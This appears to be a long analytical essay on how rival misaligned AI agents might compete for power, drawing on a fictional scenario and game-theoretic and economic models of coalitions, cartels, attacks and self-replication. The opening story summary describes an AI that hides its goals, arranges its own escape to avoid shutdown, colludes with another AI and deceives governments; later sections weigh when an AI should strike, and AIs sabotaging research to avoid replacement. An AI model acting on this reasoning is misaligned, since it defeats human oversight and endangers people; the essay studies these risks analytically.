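The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a work of fiction that explores how rival AIs might deal with one another. Its characters use three commitment devices in turn.

The story is set in 2027. Agent-4, an American AI, secretly has goals that conflict with its developers' goals, and it expects them to shut it down. It lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself, hoping for an ally in China's leading AI, Deep-1, which has also developed its own goals. Agent-4 offers better algorithms, and Deep-1 has computing power and its government's trust. They set up a joint organization with hundreds of thousands of copies of both, spread throughout the Chinese company's research. Deep-1 soon becomes the much stronger Deep-2.

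The first thing that holds Agent-4 and Deep-2 together is that they depend on each other. Each would do best to cooperate for as long as it is useful and then betray the other, but neither can seize power alone. This dependence requires no proofs or inspections, but it fails as soon as one of them can manage without the other. The story comes close to that point when Deep-2 becomes nearly as capable as Agent-4 and the Chinese company freezes its copies of Agent-4. The partnership survives because Agent-4 has escaped to other computers and both AIs still face a stronger opponent, the United States and its AI, Elara-3.

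Elara-3 is loyal to its developers and has just regained the lead. Agent-4 and Deep-2 put their chance of taking over the world at only 10 percent, and it will fall as Elara-3 improves. But they control enough weapons to do terrible damage, so they propose a settlement. Elara-3 can do as it likes with Earth. Deep-2 gets 50 percent of the rest of the universe, Agent-4 gets 25 percent, and Elara-3 gets 25 percent on behalf of the United States and its allies. The weaker side gets three-quarters of space because Elara-3 wants to avoid mass death and would rather have a small share than risk everything. A leader that cared only about paperclips would have neither reason to concede so much and would hold out for more.

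Interdependence can't protect this deal, since Elara-3 might soon be able to destroy the other two. The second safeguard is therefore physical restraint under a public arms control treaty. Governments shut down about 90 percent of the world's computing power for AI and cut the fast connections between the remaining chips, so that nobody can train a stronger system. Inspectors can check this by looking at the hardware, without understanding any AI's goals. But the shutdown is ruinously expensive and could fail if someone hides enough computers or a weapons laboratory.

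The third device is a new AI, Consensus-1, which the three AIs design together to enforce the deal. It runs on most of the world's AI chips, including new ones that can run nothing else. Making enough of these new chips takes nearly a year. Once Consensus-1 is in place, the parties need to trust only it, not one another. But if they have made a mistake in its goals, nobody may be strong enough to correct it. The three AIs are fairly sure, but not certain, that they have built the deal into it. Most governments believe that it enforces only the arms treaty, so the deal is collusion against them.

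The story is fiction, so its happy ending for the three AIs isn't evidence that such a deal would hold. Its author also considers a breakdown and a world war plausible, and chose the successful version largely because it was easier to work out. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project comments that the United States might instead have kept racing and won.

### What binding promises do for the leader

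The fictional leader survives by joining the agreement, which binding promises make possible. In the earlier example, the agents have strengths of 48, 22, 16 and 14. Without binding promises, the three weaker agents unite and refuse the leader's offers. If the war used up 20 of the 100 units at stake, the three would have 80 left to share.

If everyone can make binding promises, a treaty that gives the leader 10 units and the other three 90 is better for all four than the war. The weaker agents wanted to destroy the leader partly because they couldn't trust it to stay peaceful, and a binding promise of peace would remove that reason. But binding promises also let agents compete for allies again. Agent 14 would get about 22 units from the victorious alliance if its members shared by strength, so a binding offer of 40 from the leader would be tempting.

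The outcome therefore depends heavily on the order of commitments. If the three weaker agents first bind themselves to refuse separate offers, the leader has to negotiate with all of them at once, from a weak position. If the leader recruits agent 14 first, the other two can no longer threaten the leader.

The leader may find it harder than its rivals to be believed. Duclaux and colleagues also prove a one-sided version of their result. If one player can change its behavior without being detected, then in any stable outcome, again leaving aside random choices of program, that player does whatever is best for it given what the others do. Weaker agents of similar ability may be able to check one another, but not a leader whose workings they can't understand. The leader's intelligence would then put it at a disadvantage in negotiations, which would give it a reason to make its code easier to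 understand. It could also help build a simpler enforcer that everyone can inspect, but that would help the others only if the enforcer were strong enough to stop the leader.

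## Could the leader get out of reach before the others unite?

In most of the examples so far, every agent's strength stays fixed while the agents bargain. If the leader grows faster than the others, they have limited time to unite, because a coalition that could win this year may be too weak next year.

A small head start usually isn't enough for the leader to get out of reach. An agent that can beat each of its rivals separately may still lose to several at once, and intelligent rivals can predict where its growth will lead. In empire-building games such as *Civilization*, a player who gets ahead of computer opponents uses the gains from each conquest to make the next, until no remaining opponent can resist. The same player tends to run into an alliance when the opponents are people, and long games often settle into two blocs of roughly equal strength. The neighbors of historical empires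 often failed to unite, perhaps partly because empires communicated slowly and wanted other things besides power. Paperclip maximizers would be more like the game's players in both respects.

But the coalition comes too late if the leader has a long head start, its improvements compound quickly, or it can disable its competitors before they organize.

### How fast a lead grows

Suppose a leader has 20 units of strength and its rivals have 80 between them. If everyone's strength doubles every year, the leader keeps a fifth of the total. If the leader's doubles every six months and the rivals' still doubles every year, the leader matches all of them together after two years, when each side has 320 units. If the leader's doubles every month instead, it catches up in just over two months, when each side has about 91.

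The coalition also becomes harder to assemble as the deadline approaches. At the start, rivals with a quarter of all the non-leaders' combined strength can match the leader. In the slower race, it takes half of that strength after a year and about 70 percent after eighteen months, so fewer rivals can free-ride without leaving the alliance too weak.

In this example the leader improves faster than its rivals. A leader that only started earlier, with rivals following the same path some months behind, gains less. Its advantage over each rival then depends on how many doublings fit into its head start.

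| Everyone doubles every | Leader's strength relative to one rival, with a six-month lead | With a one-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times | 1.06 times |
| 6 months | 2 times | 1.12 times |
| 1 month | 64 times | 2 times |

If each agent's strength doubled every month, a leader six months ahead could match 64 equal rivals, but a leader one month ahead could match only two. If every round of improvement means training a successor for three to six months, as seemed common in early 2026, a leader in a close race has little time for extra rounds. An agent that could improve its own methods without a new training run might advance faster, at least until it needed more chips and power plants.

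If improvements get harder to find, a lead can shrink in relative terms. Suppose each agent gains 10 units a month instead of doubling. A six-month lead is then always 60 units. That makes the leader twice as strong as a rival when they have 120 and 60 units, but only 11 percent stronger when they have 600 and 540.

The opposite happens if growth speeds up as an agent gets bigger. Davidson (2025), in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?*, considers this possibility for countries once AI can do most human mental work, and argues that the leading country could end up with more than 99 percent of global output. Suppose that each agent's growth rate is proportional to its size, and that a leader with 20 units faces five rivals with 16 each. By the time each rival has quadrupled to 64, the leader has grown sixteenfold to 320, as much as all five together, without using better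 methods or attacking anyone. Forethought, the research organization that published the analysis, adds that a country could outgrow the world only if it tried hard. Davidson does not address whether other countries would use force to stop it.

Accelerating growth also gives the rivals a reason to unite early. If the five pooled their research and grew as a single agent of 80 units, they would start with four times the leader's growth rate. They could try to outgrow the leader instead of fighting it. In the AI Futures Project's story, the company behind Elara-3 does something like this when it merges with another company that is also trailing the leader. Their chief executives discuss the merger in the summer but complete it only in October, after a memo describing the leader's AI as dangerous is leaked. With monthly doubling, that delay could have been too long. Pooling research also makes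 each ally more dangerous to the others, so agents with conflicting goals would probably hesitate longer than two companies.

### Attack, defense and lag

A leader can also protect its position by crippling its rivals. It might break into the computers they run on and delete them, or insert small errors that quietly ruin their training. Buying up the world's computing power or gaining political influence would probably take too long if the lead is only a few months. If most of the steel is in space, the leader might be able to win without destroying its rivals. An agent that has settled a distant region is likely to be hard to dislodge, so a leader that kept the others from launching anything for long enough would get nearly all of the universe.

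The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this as a race involving three lengths of time. The attack time *A* is how long an agent needs to plan and carry out an attack that would permanently disable an undefended rival. The defense time *D* is how long the rival needs to prepare a defense, and the lag *L* is how far behind the leader it starts. The leader is ready after *A*, and the rival is safe after *L* + *D*. The leader therefore wins if

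*A* < *L* + *D*.

If an attack takes 30 days, a defense takes 3 and the rival is 15 days behind the leader, the rival is safe on day 18 and both survive. If the attack takes 6 days and the rival is 60 days behind, the leader strikes on day 6, long before the rival can begin its defense on day 60. The leader wins if either the lag or the defense time is longer than the attack time. In one of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's illustrations, someone who expects the lag to be months and an attack to take days puts the chance of a single winner at 92 percent or more.

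They tentatively expect attacking to be quicker than defending, at least at first, because of how computer security works. If a system has 100 hidden flaws and the attacker and defender each find one at random, there is a 99 percent chance that the defender has fixed a different one from the one the attacker found. If each finds all 100, the attacker has no way in. Research on cybersecurity suggests that small investments favor the attacker while large ones may favor the defender, so a rival with plenty of resources and a little time could be much safer than one in a hurry.

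The model's outcome doesn't depend on whether AI progress speeds up or slows down on the way to dangerous capabilities, as long as the three times stay the same. Bostrom argued in 2014 that this does matter. Suppose an AI takes nine months to go from human level to driving most of its own improvement, and another three to reach strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead then reaches superintelligence in month 12, while its competitor's AI doesn't start driving most of its own improvement until month 15. The disagreement is about whether a much smarter attacker can break a finished defense. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume it can't, which seems generous to the defender if the leader keeps growing. They leave open whether it would be better to make the outcome depend on relative strength.

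A leader that could attack before the others unite might still choose not to. Suppose it values victory at 100, peace at 40 and a failed attack at 30, because the victim stops trading with it. Attacking then pays if the chance of success is more than one in seven. If the survivors of a failed attack would destroy the leader, leaving it with 0, the chance has to be more than 40 percent. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that an agent that knows it is ahead will usually attack unless failure carries a substantial penalty. A coalition could impose that penalty even if it formed only after the attack.

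More rivals make an attack less attractive. If the leader has an independent 90 percent chance of disabling each rival in time, its chance of disabling them all is 73 percent with three rivals and 35 percent with ten. Dividing its resources among the attacks would lower those chances further. An agent that isn't sure it is the leader also has to consider that another agent may already be preparing to strike, so it may do better to spend its time on defense.

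The model has no alliances, but adding one can change the result, because a coalition can save its members without being strong enough to attack. Suppose an attack takes 30 days to prepare and a defense takes 20, and three rivals start 5, 15 and 20 days behind the leader. Working alone, they are ready on days 25, 35 and 40, so only the first survives. If the first gives its finished defense to the others on day 25 and they can use it right away, all three survive. The first rival has good reason to share, since otherwise it will soon face a leader that has absorbed the other two.

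Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also assume that the agents act once and don't bargain. They justify leaving out bargaining by the commitment problem, which is that a leader could take a rival's concessions and attack anyway. This justification depends on AIs being unable to solve that problem.

### Striking now or waiting

An agent that can't win yet has to decide how long to wait. Waiting makes it stronger, but it also gives others time to build more competitors. Suppose a paperclip maximizer is the only such agent today and has a 1 percent chance of seizing power from humanity. Suppose also that any agents that appear later will fight it for what it wins, each with an equal chance of winning that final war. Its overall chance of success is then the chance of seizing power divided by the number of agents.

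The table compares two cases. In the first, the chance of seizing power doubles every year until it reaches 100 percent, while the number of agents grows by half every year. In the second, the two growth rates are swapped.

| Years waited | Overall chance if its power grows faster | Overall chance if the number of agents grows faster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 0.56% |
| 4 | 3.2% | 0.32% |
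| 6 | 5.6% | 0.18% |
| 8 | 3.9% | 0.10% |

In the first case, the agent should wait until its chance of seizing power stops rising, which happens after about six and a half years, and then strike. It might strike sooner if it had a quicker plan. A plan with a 50 percent chance of working can be better than a certain one that takes years longer, because the agent will face fewer competitors when the quicker plan finishes.

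The second case is the "kamikaze" scenario. The agent's overall chance of success is never better than it is today, so it attacks at once, even if that chance is one in a million and it will almost certainly fail. Slow-growing agents are therefore the most likely to attack early, and if there are many of them, there might be a long series of failed attacks. An old version of an AI could be in this position if its developers are about to replace it with a new version that has different goals.

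The agent might also slow the others down, for example by sabotaging AI companies or staging a disaster that makes people afraid to build more AI. If too many competitors appear before this works, the agent would have done better to strike at the start.

In another scenario, the agents act like crabs in a bucket, pulling back any that climbs toward the rim. Suppose that whichever agent defeats humanity can destroy every other AI with the same blow. Once one agent gets close, stopping it becomes the most urgent goal of all the others, even those that were fighting one another the day before. After they stop it, another agent takes the lead, and they stop that one too. This is the clearest version of the prediction that weaker agents will unite against any leader, but it requires them to notice the leader's progress in time. An agent that secretly doubles its strength every month may be able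 to destroy the others before they notice.

The kamikaze prediction is weaker than it looks because it depends on the agent having no options except to wait or attack. A risk-neutral agent with a 1 percent chance of winning everything would rather accept a guaranteed 2 percent share. It is likely to attack only if nobody makes such an offer, or if it doesn't expect anyone to honor one.

### Would the leader want to grow?

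All of this assumes that the leader wants more power. Gans argues that a paperclip maximizer might not, because it would have to get that power from another AI that it couldn't control. Gans first explained the idea in *Can a superintelligence self-regulate and not destroy us?* (Digitopoly, 2017), describing it as preliminary, and published a version of the full paper in *AI & Society* in 2026.

The argument is set in the jungle economy, where stronger agents take what they want from weaker ones, and the paperclip maximizer starts with no power. If it can turn resources into strength, it ends up with everything, provided that each increase in strength brings in more resources than it uses and that what the maximizer has already taken is enough for the next increase. An agent with 10 units can't take 30 units from a neighbor if becoming strong enough requires 12.

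Gans then adds two assumptions. An AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialized goals, and gaining power requires an AI whose goal is power. That power-seeking AI would use whatever it seized to gain still more power, and since it would be stronger than its creator, it would take the creator's steel as well. This would leave the paperclip maximizer with no clips, so it never switches the power-seeking AI on. It can safely use a research AI, which has no power to seize anything and would have the same reason not to create a power-seeker. The paperclip maximizer would then have to trade for its steel.

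One objection is that the creator could give the helper a better goal, such as collecting steel and handing it over. Gans replies that the helper could never be certain its job was finished, so it would keep itself running in case its creator needed more, and go on building up power with resources that could have become clips. This is a plausible source of conflict, but it doesn't show that the creator would end up with nothing. A helper that wasted 90 percent of a galaxy's steel and delivered the rest would still be well worth building for a paperclip maximizer.

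Uncertainty weakens the result further. Suppose the agent can safely make 1 million clips, or create a helper that has one chance in a thousand of staying loyal and will make a trillion clips if it does. Creating the helper yields a billion clips on average, so a risk-neutral agent does it. People facing a similar choice can wait for somebody else to find a safer method, because other people share many of their values. A paperclip maximizer may be the only agent that will ever care about its clips, so it gains much less by waiting for others.

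Gans recognizes that the first assumption is crucial. If an AI can become more powerful while holding itself to its original goal, it needs no helper, and the disaster is possible again. Gans leaves open whether an AI could do this and recommends research on the question.

### Fear of an improved successor

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2024) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that self-improvement requires specialized helpers. People worry about building an AI that is smarter than they are and has different goals. An AI that could build a smarter AI, or turn itself into one, should have the same worry.

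The AI may not be able to pass on its goal by copying the reward formula its developers used in training, because it may not care about that formula. Salib describes an AI that researchers rewarded for opening chests, in a game where chests were more plentiful than keys. When they moved it to a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for. It had apparently learned to value the keys themselves. Similarly, an AI rewarded for making paperclips by bending wire might come to value the bending. If it trained a successor with the same rewards, the successor might discover casting and come to value that instead. The successor would make more clips, but the original AI would see it as a competitor for metal.

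The AI can't easily copy its real goal either, because the goal is spread across billions of numbers that nobody knows how to read. It could make exact copies of itself, but a goal that refers to "me" turns every copy into a competitor, and large groups can behave in ways that none of their members want. Faster hardware would be safer, but Salib points out that the AI might have to build a chip factory, which people could notice, and that thinking much faster could change its priorities.

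Whether an AI holds back from improving itself depends on which of three abilities it gains first: improving itself, recognizing the danger, or making sure that an improved version shares its goals. Salib thinks recognizing the danger is the easiest, because an AI has to understand goals and capabilities to improve itself deliberately. Ensuring shared goals is probably the hardest, because only a few of the many ways to build a more capable AI preserve the goal. Salib therefore predicts that progress will level off for a while at roughly human level, "at least if AIs have their way".

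This argument applies better to AIs trained like today's than to the textbook paperclip maximizer. An agent with an explicit goal of maximizing paperclips in the universe could write that goal into its successor and wouldn't care how the clips were made. It would still need to check that the successor pursued the goal, but it would know exactly what to check for. An AI may also find a way to pass on goals that nobody wrote down. In the AI Futures Project's story, Agent-4's main task before it escapes is to steer its company's research so that its successors will share its goals. The story assumes this is possible, and Salib gives reasons to doubt it, but neither shows how hard the problem would be for an AI better at research than any human.

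Competition is a separate difficulty, because an AI that would rather not improve itself may do so if it expects its rivals to. Salib suggests that AIs could resist such a race by showing one another their code, and that it would help if only a few of them could improve themselves. The situation may resemble a stag hunt, in which everyone is content to hold back as long as everyone else does. But human developers could keep building stronger systems whatever the existing AIs preferred. Salib considers that AIs might secretly sabotage that research, by corrupting data or adding bugs, to avoid being replaced.

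A pause would also suit some agents better than others. Suppose the agents with strengths of 48, 22, 16 and 14 agree to stop improving and divide 100 units in proportion to strength. Any of them could secretly build a successor that would win all 100 units for its creator if it stayed loyal and leave its creator with nothing if it didn't. Agent 48 would take that gamble only if the chance of loyalty were above 48 percent, but agent 14 would take it at any chance above 14 percent. Fear of successors therefore restrains the leader more than its rivals, as long as the leader expects to keep its 48 units. If it expects the others to unite and destroy it, it has nothing to lose and should build the successor however poor the odds. Rivals that want the leader to stop growing have to offer it a share it believes it can keep.

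## What changes if the agents must buy and sell?

If some authority prevents theft and violence, the agents have to buy their wire, energy and computing power and compete for customers. The dominant agent is the firm with the lowest costs or the largest sales. Its rivals can't seize its factories, so they have to hurt it through the market.

Weaker agents can ally against the leader in several ways. Two of them can merge into one firm, or stay separate and form a price cartel, agreeing to sell less and charge more. They can also share technology to lower their costs, buy wire together to get better terms, or refuse to sell the leader something it needs. Some of these alliances weaken the leader, but others make it richer.

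### A merger that helps the firm outside it

In the economist Antoine Cournot's 1838 model, each firm decides how much to sell, and the price depends on the total. Suppose three identical firms have no costs and the price is P = 1 − Q, where Q is their total sales. If two of them sell 1/4 each, the third earns *q*(1/2 − *q*) from selling *q*, which is highest at *q* = 1/4. So each sells 1/4 at a price of 1/4 and earns 1/16.

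If two of the firms merge, only two sellers remain. Each sells 1/3 at a price of 1/3 and earns 1/9. The merged pair used to earn 1/8 in total, so the merger cuts its profit by about 11 percent. The outsider's profit rises by 78 percent, from 1/16 to 1/9.

The merged firm could have gone on selling 1/2 and earning 1/8. But while the outsider sells 1/4, the merged firm can raise its profit to 9/64 by cutting its sales to 3/8. The cut raises the price, the outsider responds by selling more, and the merged firm ends up earning less than 1/8. Salant, Switzer and Reynolds (1980) discovered this effect in *Losses from Merger*. They showed that with a straight-line demand like this one and equal, constant unit costs, a merger of two firms always lowers their combined profit if any other firm remains, and so does any merger of less than 80 percent of the firms.

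If the merged firm could bind itself to sell 1/2, the outsider would do best to stay at 1/4, and the pair would earn 1/8, the same as before the merger. AI agents that could make such commitments would therefore avoid the loss in this example, but they still wouldn't gain by merging. Salant and colleagues also mention the objection that firms sophisticated enough to merge might not compete as naively as Cournot's model assumes afterwards.

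A firm can earn more by staying out of a profitable merger than by joining it. If nine out of ten firms merge, each member's profit rises from 1/121 to 1/81, but the tenth firm earns 1/9. *Coalitional Approaches to Collusive Agreements in Oligopoly Games* (Currarini and Marini, 2014) describes a model by Francis Bloch in which firms propose mergers in turn, and those that move early stay independent and leave the others to merge. In a market, the leader can free-ride on the weaker agents' alliance, whereas in a war against the leader, the weaker agents were tempted to free-ride on one another.

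### Competing on price, or on cost

The result changes if firms sell somewhat different products and set prices instead of quantities. Deneckere and Davidson (1985), in *Incentives to Form Coalitions with Bertrand Competition*, found that mergers of any size are then profitable, and larger ones are more profitable, because the other firms raise their prices when the merged firm raises its own.

Suppose each of three firms sells 1 minus twice its own price plus half of each rival's price, again without costs. Each charges 0.33 and earns 0.222. If two merge, they raise their prices to 0.39 and the outsider raises its to 0.35. Each merged firm's profit rises 3 percent, but the outsider's rises 9 percent.

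The right model depends partly on how the agents produce. Kreps and Scheinkman, in *Quantity precommitment and Bertrand competition yield Cournot outcomes*, show that if firms produce first and then compete on price, the result is the same as when they compete on quantity. A wire maker that must build its mills years in advance is probably closer to that case than a firm that can rent more computers overnight.

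Rivals also have to consider what the leader will do with its money. Suppose the agents later bid for a fixed stock of steel, and each gets a share in proportion to its profits. The merger raises the outsider's share from a third to a half in the quantity example, and from 33.3 to 34.5 percent in the price example. The merged firms in the price example therefore get less steel than before, even though their profits rise.

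Agents that foresaw this would compete harder from the start. *Contest vs. Competition in Cournot* (2025) considers two firms that each want only to earn more than the other. Both sell so much that the price falls to the cost of production, leaving neither with a profit. Paperclip maximizers with other uses for their money wouldn't give up all their profit, but they would have less reason than ordinary firms to keep prices high for all sellers.

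An alliance that lowers costs is more promising. Suppose the price is again 1 − Q, the leader has no costs, and two weaker firms each have a cost of 0.2 per unit. The table compares the weaker firms' options.

| The two weaker firms | Their joint profit | Leader's profit | Leader's share of all profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay separate, with costs of 0.2 | 0.045 | 0.123 | 73% |
| Merge, with costs of 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.160 | 80% |
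| Merge and cut costs to 0.1 | 0.071 | 0.134 | 65% |
| Stay separate but share technology that cuts costs to 0.1 | 0.080 | 0.090 | 53% |

The merger is profitable for its members if it lowers their costs below about 0.18, but it reduces the leader's profit only if their costs fall below 0.05. Above that level, the leader gains more from having one fewer competitor than it loses from the merged firm's lower costs. If the two firms share the technology without merging, any reduction in their costs lowers the leader's profit. At a cost of 0.1, sharing also earns them more than merging would. But as with pooled research, each would make the other a more dangerous rival.

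### One large firm and many small ones

Economists have another model for a market with one large firm and many small ones. *Leader, Or Just Dominant?* (von der Fehr, 2010) traces it from Karl Forchheimer in 1908 to George Stigler's standard version of 1940. The small firms, called the competitive fringe, are too small to affect the price, so they sell whatever they can profitably make at that price. The dominant firm works out how much they will sell at each price, then sets the price that is most profitable for itself.

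Suppose the small firms together supply an amount equal to the price, P, so at a price of 1/4 they sell 1/4. Total demand is 1 − P, which leaves 1 − 2P for the leader. If the leader has no costs, it earns P(1 − 2P), which is highest when P is 1/4. At that price it sells 1/2 and earns 1/8. Without the small firms it would charge 1/2 and earn 1/4, so they halve its profit without any agreement among themselves.

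von der Fehr objects that the standard version quietly gives the leader the first move and the power to commit to it. If the leader instead had to take the small firms' supply as given, it would sell 1/3 at a price of 1/3 and earn only 1/9. Being able to make binding promises is therefore worth something to a leader even in a market.

If better technology doubles the amount the small firms supply at any price, the price falls to 1/6 and the leader's profit falls by a third, to 1/12. The small firms' combined profit also falls, from 1/32 to 1/36, because most of the benefit goes to customers. Small firms that care only about profit might therefore keep their discoveries to themselves. Rivals bidding for the same steel might still share them, since the leader would earn 75 percent of all profit instead of 80.

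The fringe of small firms may not last if one firm has a large enough advantage. Berck and Perloff (1987), in *The Dynamic Annihilation of a Rational Competitive Fringe*, study a leader with lower costs than its rivals, unlimited capacity and the ability to commit to future prices. In earlier models some small firms survived, but firms in those models decided whether to enter by looking only at current profits. If the small firms can foresee prices, the leader eventually drives all of them out. It charges less than their costs for a while, but never less than its own, and then raises the price to the highest level that still keeps new firms out.

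In one numerical example, the leader earns $9,472 if the small firms foresee its plan and $7,354 if they don't. The small firms also do better with foresight, earning $212 instead of $141, because fewer of them enter a market they will have to leave. The leader would therefore gain by announcing its plan. These gains come at the expense of customers, whose benefit falls from $8,870 to $5,715.

### Why cartels invite cheating and entry

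A cartel can raise prices without a merger, but its members have to keep their word. If the three firms without costs sell 1/6 each, the price is 1/2 and each earns 1/12, the most they can earn in equal shares. If one firm sells 1/3 instead while the other two keep to the agreement, it earns 1/9 and they earn 1/18 each. If the cartel then collapses for good, each firm goes back to earning 1/16. The cheater gains 1/36 once and loses 1/48 in every later round, so cheating is profitable only if the firm cares little about the future or can hide what it did.

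*What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviewed many studies of real cartels. The average cartel lasted about five years, but many broke up within a year and some lasted for decades. These figures cover only cartels that were discovered, which may not be typical. Cheating destroyed some of them, but the most common causes of failure were the entry of new firms and disputes over how to adjust the agreement when conditions changed. Successful cartels worked to monitor their members, for instance by selling through a joint agency, and mostly avoided expensive price wars.

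AI agents might monitor one another more easily if they can read one another's code, and AI pricing agents have kept prices high in some simulations. But better monitoring doesn't keep new sellers out. A newcomer with a cost of 0.3 per unit would lose money at a price of 0.25, but it can make money at the cartel's price of 0.5.

If the weaker agents form a cartel without the leader, the leader gains from their high price, just as it gains from their merger. They do better by including it. Levenstein and Suslow describe research on large members that stabilize a cartel by cutting their own sales when demand is weak, as some economists think Saudi Arabia does in OPEC. But small members may struggle to discipline a large one. A cartel of all the agents colludes against their customers, and is the market equivalent of settling with the leader instead of fighting it.

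### Cutting off the leader's supplies

Rivals can hurt the leader more directly by making its inputs expensive. In the earlier case of three firms without costs, if two of them arrange for the leader to pay 0.1 for the wire in each unit it sells, the leader's profit falls from 0.063 to 0.031 and each rival's rises from 0.063 to 0.076. Unlike a merger, this helps the allies and hurts the leader.

If the smaller agents buy together, they might have the bargaining power to make a supplier refuse to serve the leader. Suppose four agents account for 48, 22, 16 and 14 percent of a supplier's sales. As in a war, the three smaller agents outweigh the leader only if they all act together. If they threaten to take their 52 percent elsewhere, the supplier loses less by refusing the leader than by losing them. But the threat achieves little if another supplier can serve the leader.

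The leader can also bid. In the wire example, it loses 0.032 if its supply becomes more expensive, while its two rivals together gain only 0.026, so a supplier that takes the highest offer would side with the leader. The rivals could justify a higher bid if they also valued weakening the leader, as they would before an auction for steel, because the leader's share of all profit would drop from 33 to 17 percent.

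If the weaker agents themselves own what the leader needs, they can refuse to sell it. If the leader needs electricity and its three rivals own all the power stations, a joint refusal could shut its factories, but any one of the three could sell to it at an enormous price. A cartel has the same weakness, but the target of a boycott also has a strong reason to pay someone to cheat. The leader may also control something its rivals need, and it can stop selling to one of them without coordinating with anybody.

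### What a paperclip maximizer does with its profit

A profit-maximizing firm seeks money for its owners, whereas a paperclip maximizer would eventually turn all its money into clips. Whether this difference affects its prices depends on which clips count toward its goal.

Suppose an agent is the only seller of clips, the price is 1 − Q, where Q is the number of clips sold, and the wire for each clip costs 0.2. A profit maximizer would sell 0.4 clips at a price of 0.6 and make a profit of 0.16. An agent that counts only the clips in its own pile would sell the same amount at the same price, then spend the 0.16 on wire for 0.8 clips to keep.

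An agent that wants as many red clips as possible to exist, no matter who owns them, also counts the ones it sells. It spends all its revenue on wire, so the number of clips it makes is its revenue divided by 0.2. Revenue is highest when it sells 0.5 clips at a price of 0.5, which lets it make 1.25 clips and keep 0.75. At the profit maximizer's price, it would have made only 1.2. The cost of wire doesn't affect the price it chooses, because it would have wanted to make the clips it sells anyway.

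*Incentives for Anticompetitive Behavior by Public Enterprises* (Sappington and Sidak, 2003) analyzes state-owned firms that value revenue as well as profit, and finds that they act as if their costs were subsidized. If such a firm values the two equally and a price cut of 1 percent raises its unit sales by 3 percent, it will sell a product that costs 10 for 7.50, where a profit maximizer would charge 15. Its threat to keep prices below cost indefinitely is believable because it prefers those prices. In 2001 the European Commission found that Deutsche Post had used profits from its letter monopoly to sell parcel delivery below cost.

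The merger problem remains under this new goal. If a red-clip, a blue-clip and a green-clip agent all ignore the cost of wire, they will behave like the three firms without costs, each selling 1/4 at a price of 1/4. If two of them merge, their combined production falls from 0.63 to 0.56 clips, while the third agent's rises from 0.31 to 0.56.

The agent's price also depends on how well it can invest. If money put into factories now will buy four times as many clips later, the red-clip monopolist should charge 0.575. The better its investments, the closer its price gets to the profit maximizer's 0.6. It charges high prices only to pay for later production, so it would lower them once it ran out of good investments. Until then, customers might have trouble telling it apart from an ordinary firm.

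A red-clip agent's goal can make it more profitable than a firm that cares only about profit. If the agent has no good investments and shares the market with a profit maximizer that has the same wire costs, it sells 0.4 clips and its rival cuts back to 0.2. The agent makes a profit of 0.08 and its rival makes 0.04, whereas two profit maximizers would have made 0.071 each. This works only if the rival cuts back. Two agents that both ignore the cost of wire, as this one does, would make 0.044 each.

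Sappington and Sidak also find that a firm that cares less about profit will do more to raise a rival's costs, for example by gaining control of an essential input. The rival then has to raise its price, which drives customers to the firm, and the firm values those extra sales more than a profit maximizer would. This suggests that clip-makers would fight harder than ordinary firms over supplies of wire and power.

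### What the market does to machines nobody can inspect

So far, the agents have competed with fixed goals. In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) ask which machines a competitive market would favor if machines copied themselves with occasional small errors.

In the model, firms buy machines and supply them with electricity. Each machine's software determines how much of its output is copies of itself, software included, and how much is goods for people. Suppose each machine makes three units of output. In the efficient economy, it makes one copy to replace itself and two units of goods. Now suppose a copying error produces a machine that makes 1.1 copies and 1.9 units of goods.

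If buyers can read the code, the market can stop the error from spreading. Copies of the faulty machine sell for almost nothing, so firms have little reason to give them electricity, and they reproduce slowly and die out. If nobody can read the code, all machines sell at the same price and get the same electricity. After 50 generations, the faulty kind has grown about 117 times as much as the normal kind. Ely and Szentes prove that in this case the only stable outcome is that machines make only more machines and people consume nothing.

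Good but imperfect inspection leads to the same outcome. Suppose buyers can measure how many copies a machine made to within 0.1, with large errors rare, and scrap every copy from a machine whose measured count would be impossible for a normal one. If the errors follow a bell-like distribution, buyers catch a machine that makes 5 percent too many copies about 12 percent of the time, so its kind shrinks. They catch a machine that makes 1 percent too many only about 0.5 percent of the time, so its kind still grows by about 0.5 percent per generation. A small enough excess always adds more copies than inspection removes.

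This argument holds only if the chance of an error falls to zero as its size nears the maximum. If all errors up to 0.1 were equally likely, inspectors who scrapped the copies would catch small deviations often enough to stop them. The proof shows where the economy could settle, but not how long that would take. It also leaves out any effort by governments or buyers to change the rules along the way.

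Other models give more hopeful results. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) shows that if many AI agents each differ from what a user wants by independent random errors, the average of a large enough group will closely match the user's wishes. This helps when the set of agents is fixed, but if the agents reproduce, selection favors errors in one direction, and they no longer cancel out. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) finds that selection can favor AIs that serve people, even when doing so reduces their own replication, if people direct enough of their rewards to those AIs. This again requires people to be able to tell which AIs serve them.

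A paperclip maximizer that ran its factories with such machines would have the same problem as the humans. Paperclips would take the place of consumption goods, and its workforce could drift towards making only more workers. To prevent this, the maximizer would need to read its machines' code almost perfectly, or check each copy before switching it on.

### When the leader can ignore the rules

All these results depend on rules that somebody can enforce. Berck and Perloff suggest that the threat of antitrust action may explain why real dominant firms don't drive out all their competitors. American courts at the time commonly found monopoly power when a firm had more than 70 percent of a market, and General Motors apparently treated 60 percent as its limit. An agent that no court could punish would have no such limit. Ely and Szentes assume that people control the electricity and can unplug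 any machine, which they call a best case. That assumption would fail for an agent that had its own power stations and could defend them.

Profits can also buy weapons. In the example where the leader has no costs and its two rivals have costs of 0.2, suppose all three spend the same fraction of their profits on arms. The leader then acquires 73 percent of the arms, or 80 percent if its rivals merge without becoming more efficient. If they instead share technology that halves their costs, the leader still acquires 53 percent. The rivals would need to get their costs below about 0.09 to match the leader's arms with their combined total. Unless the authority that enforces the rules is strong enough to make up the difference, the leader could obey the rules until it had bought a decisive advantage, then seize its rivals' factories.

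## What difference do many outside actors make?

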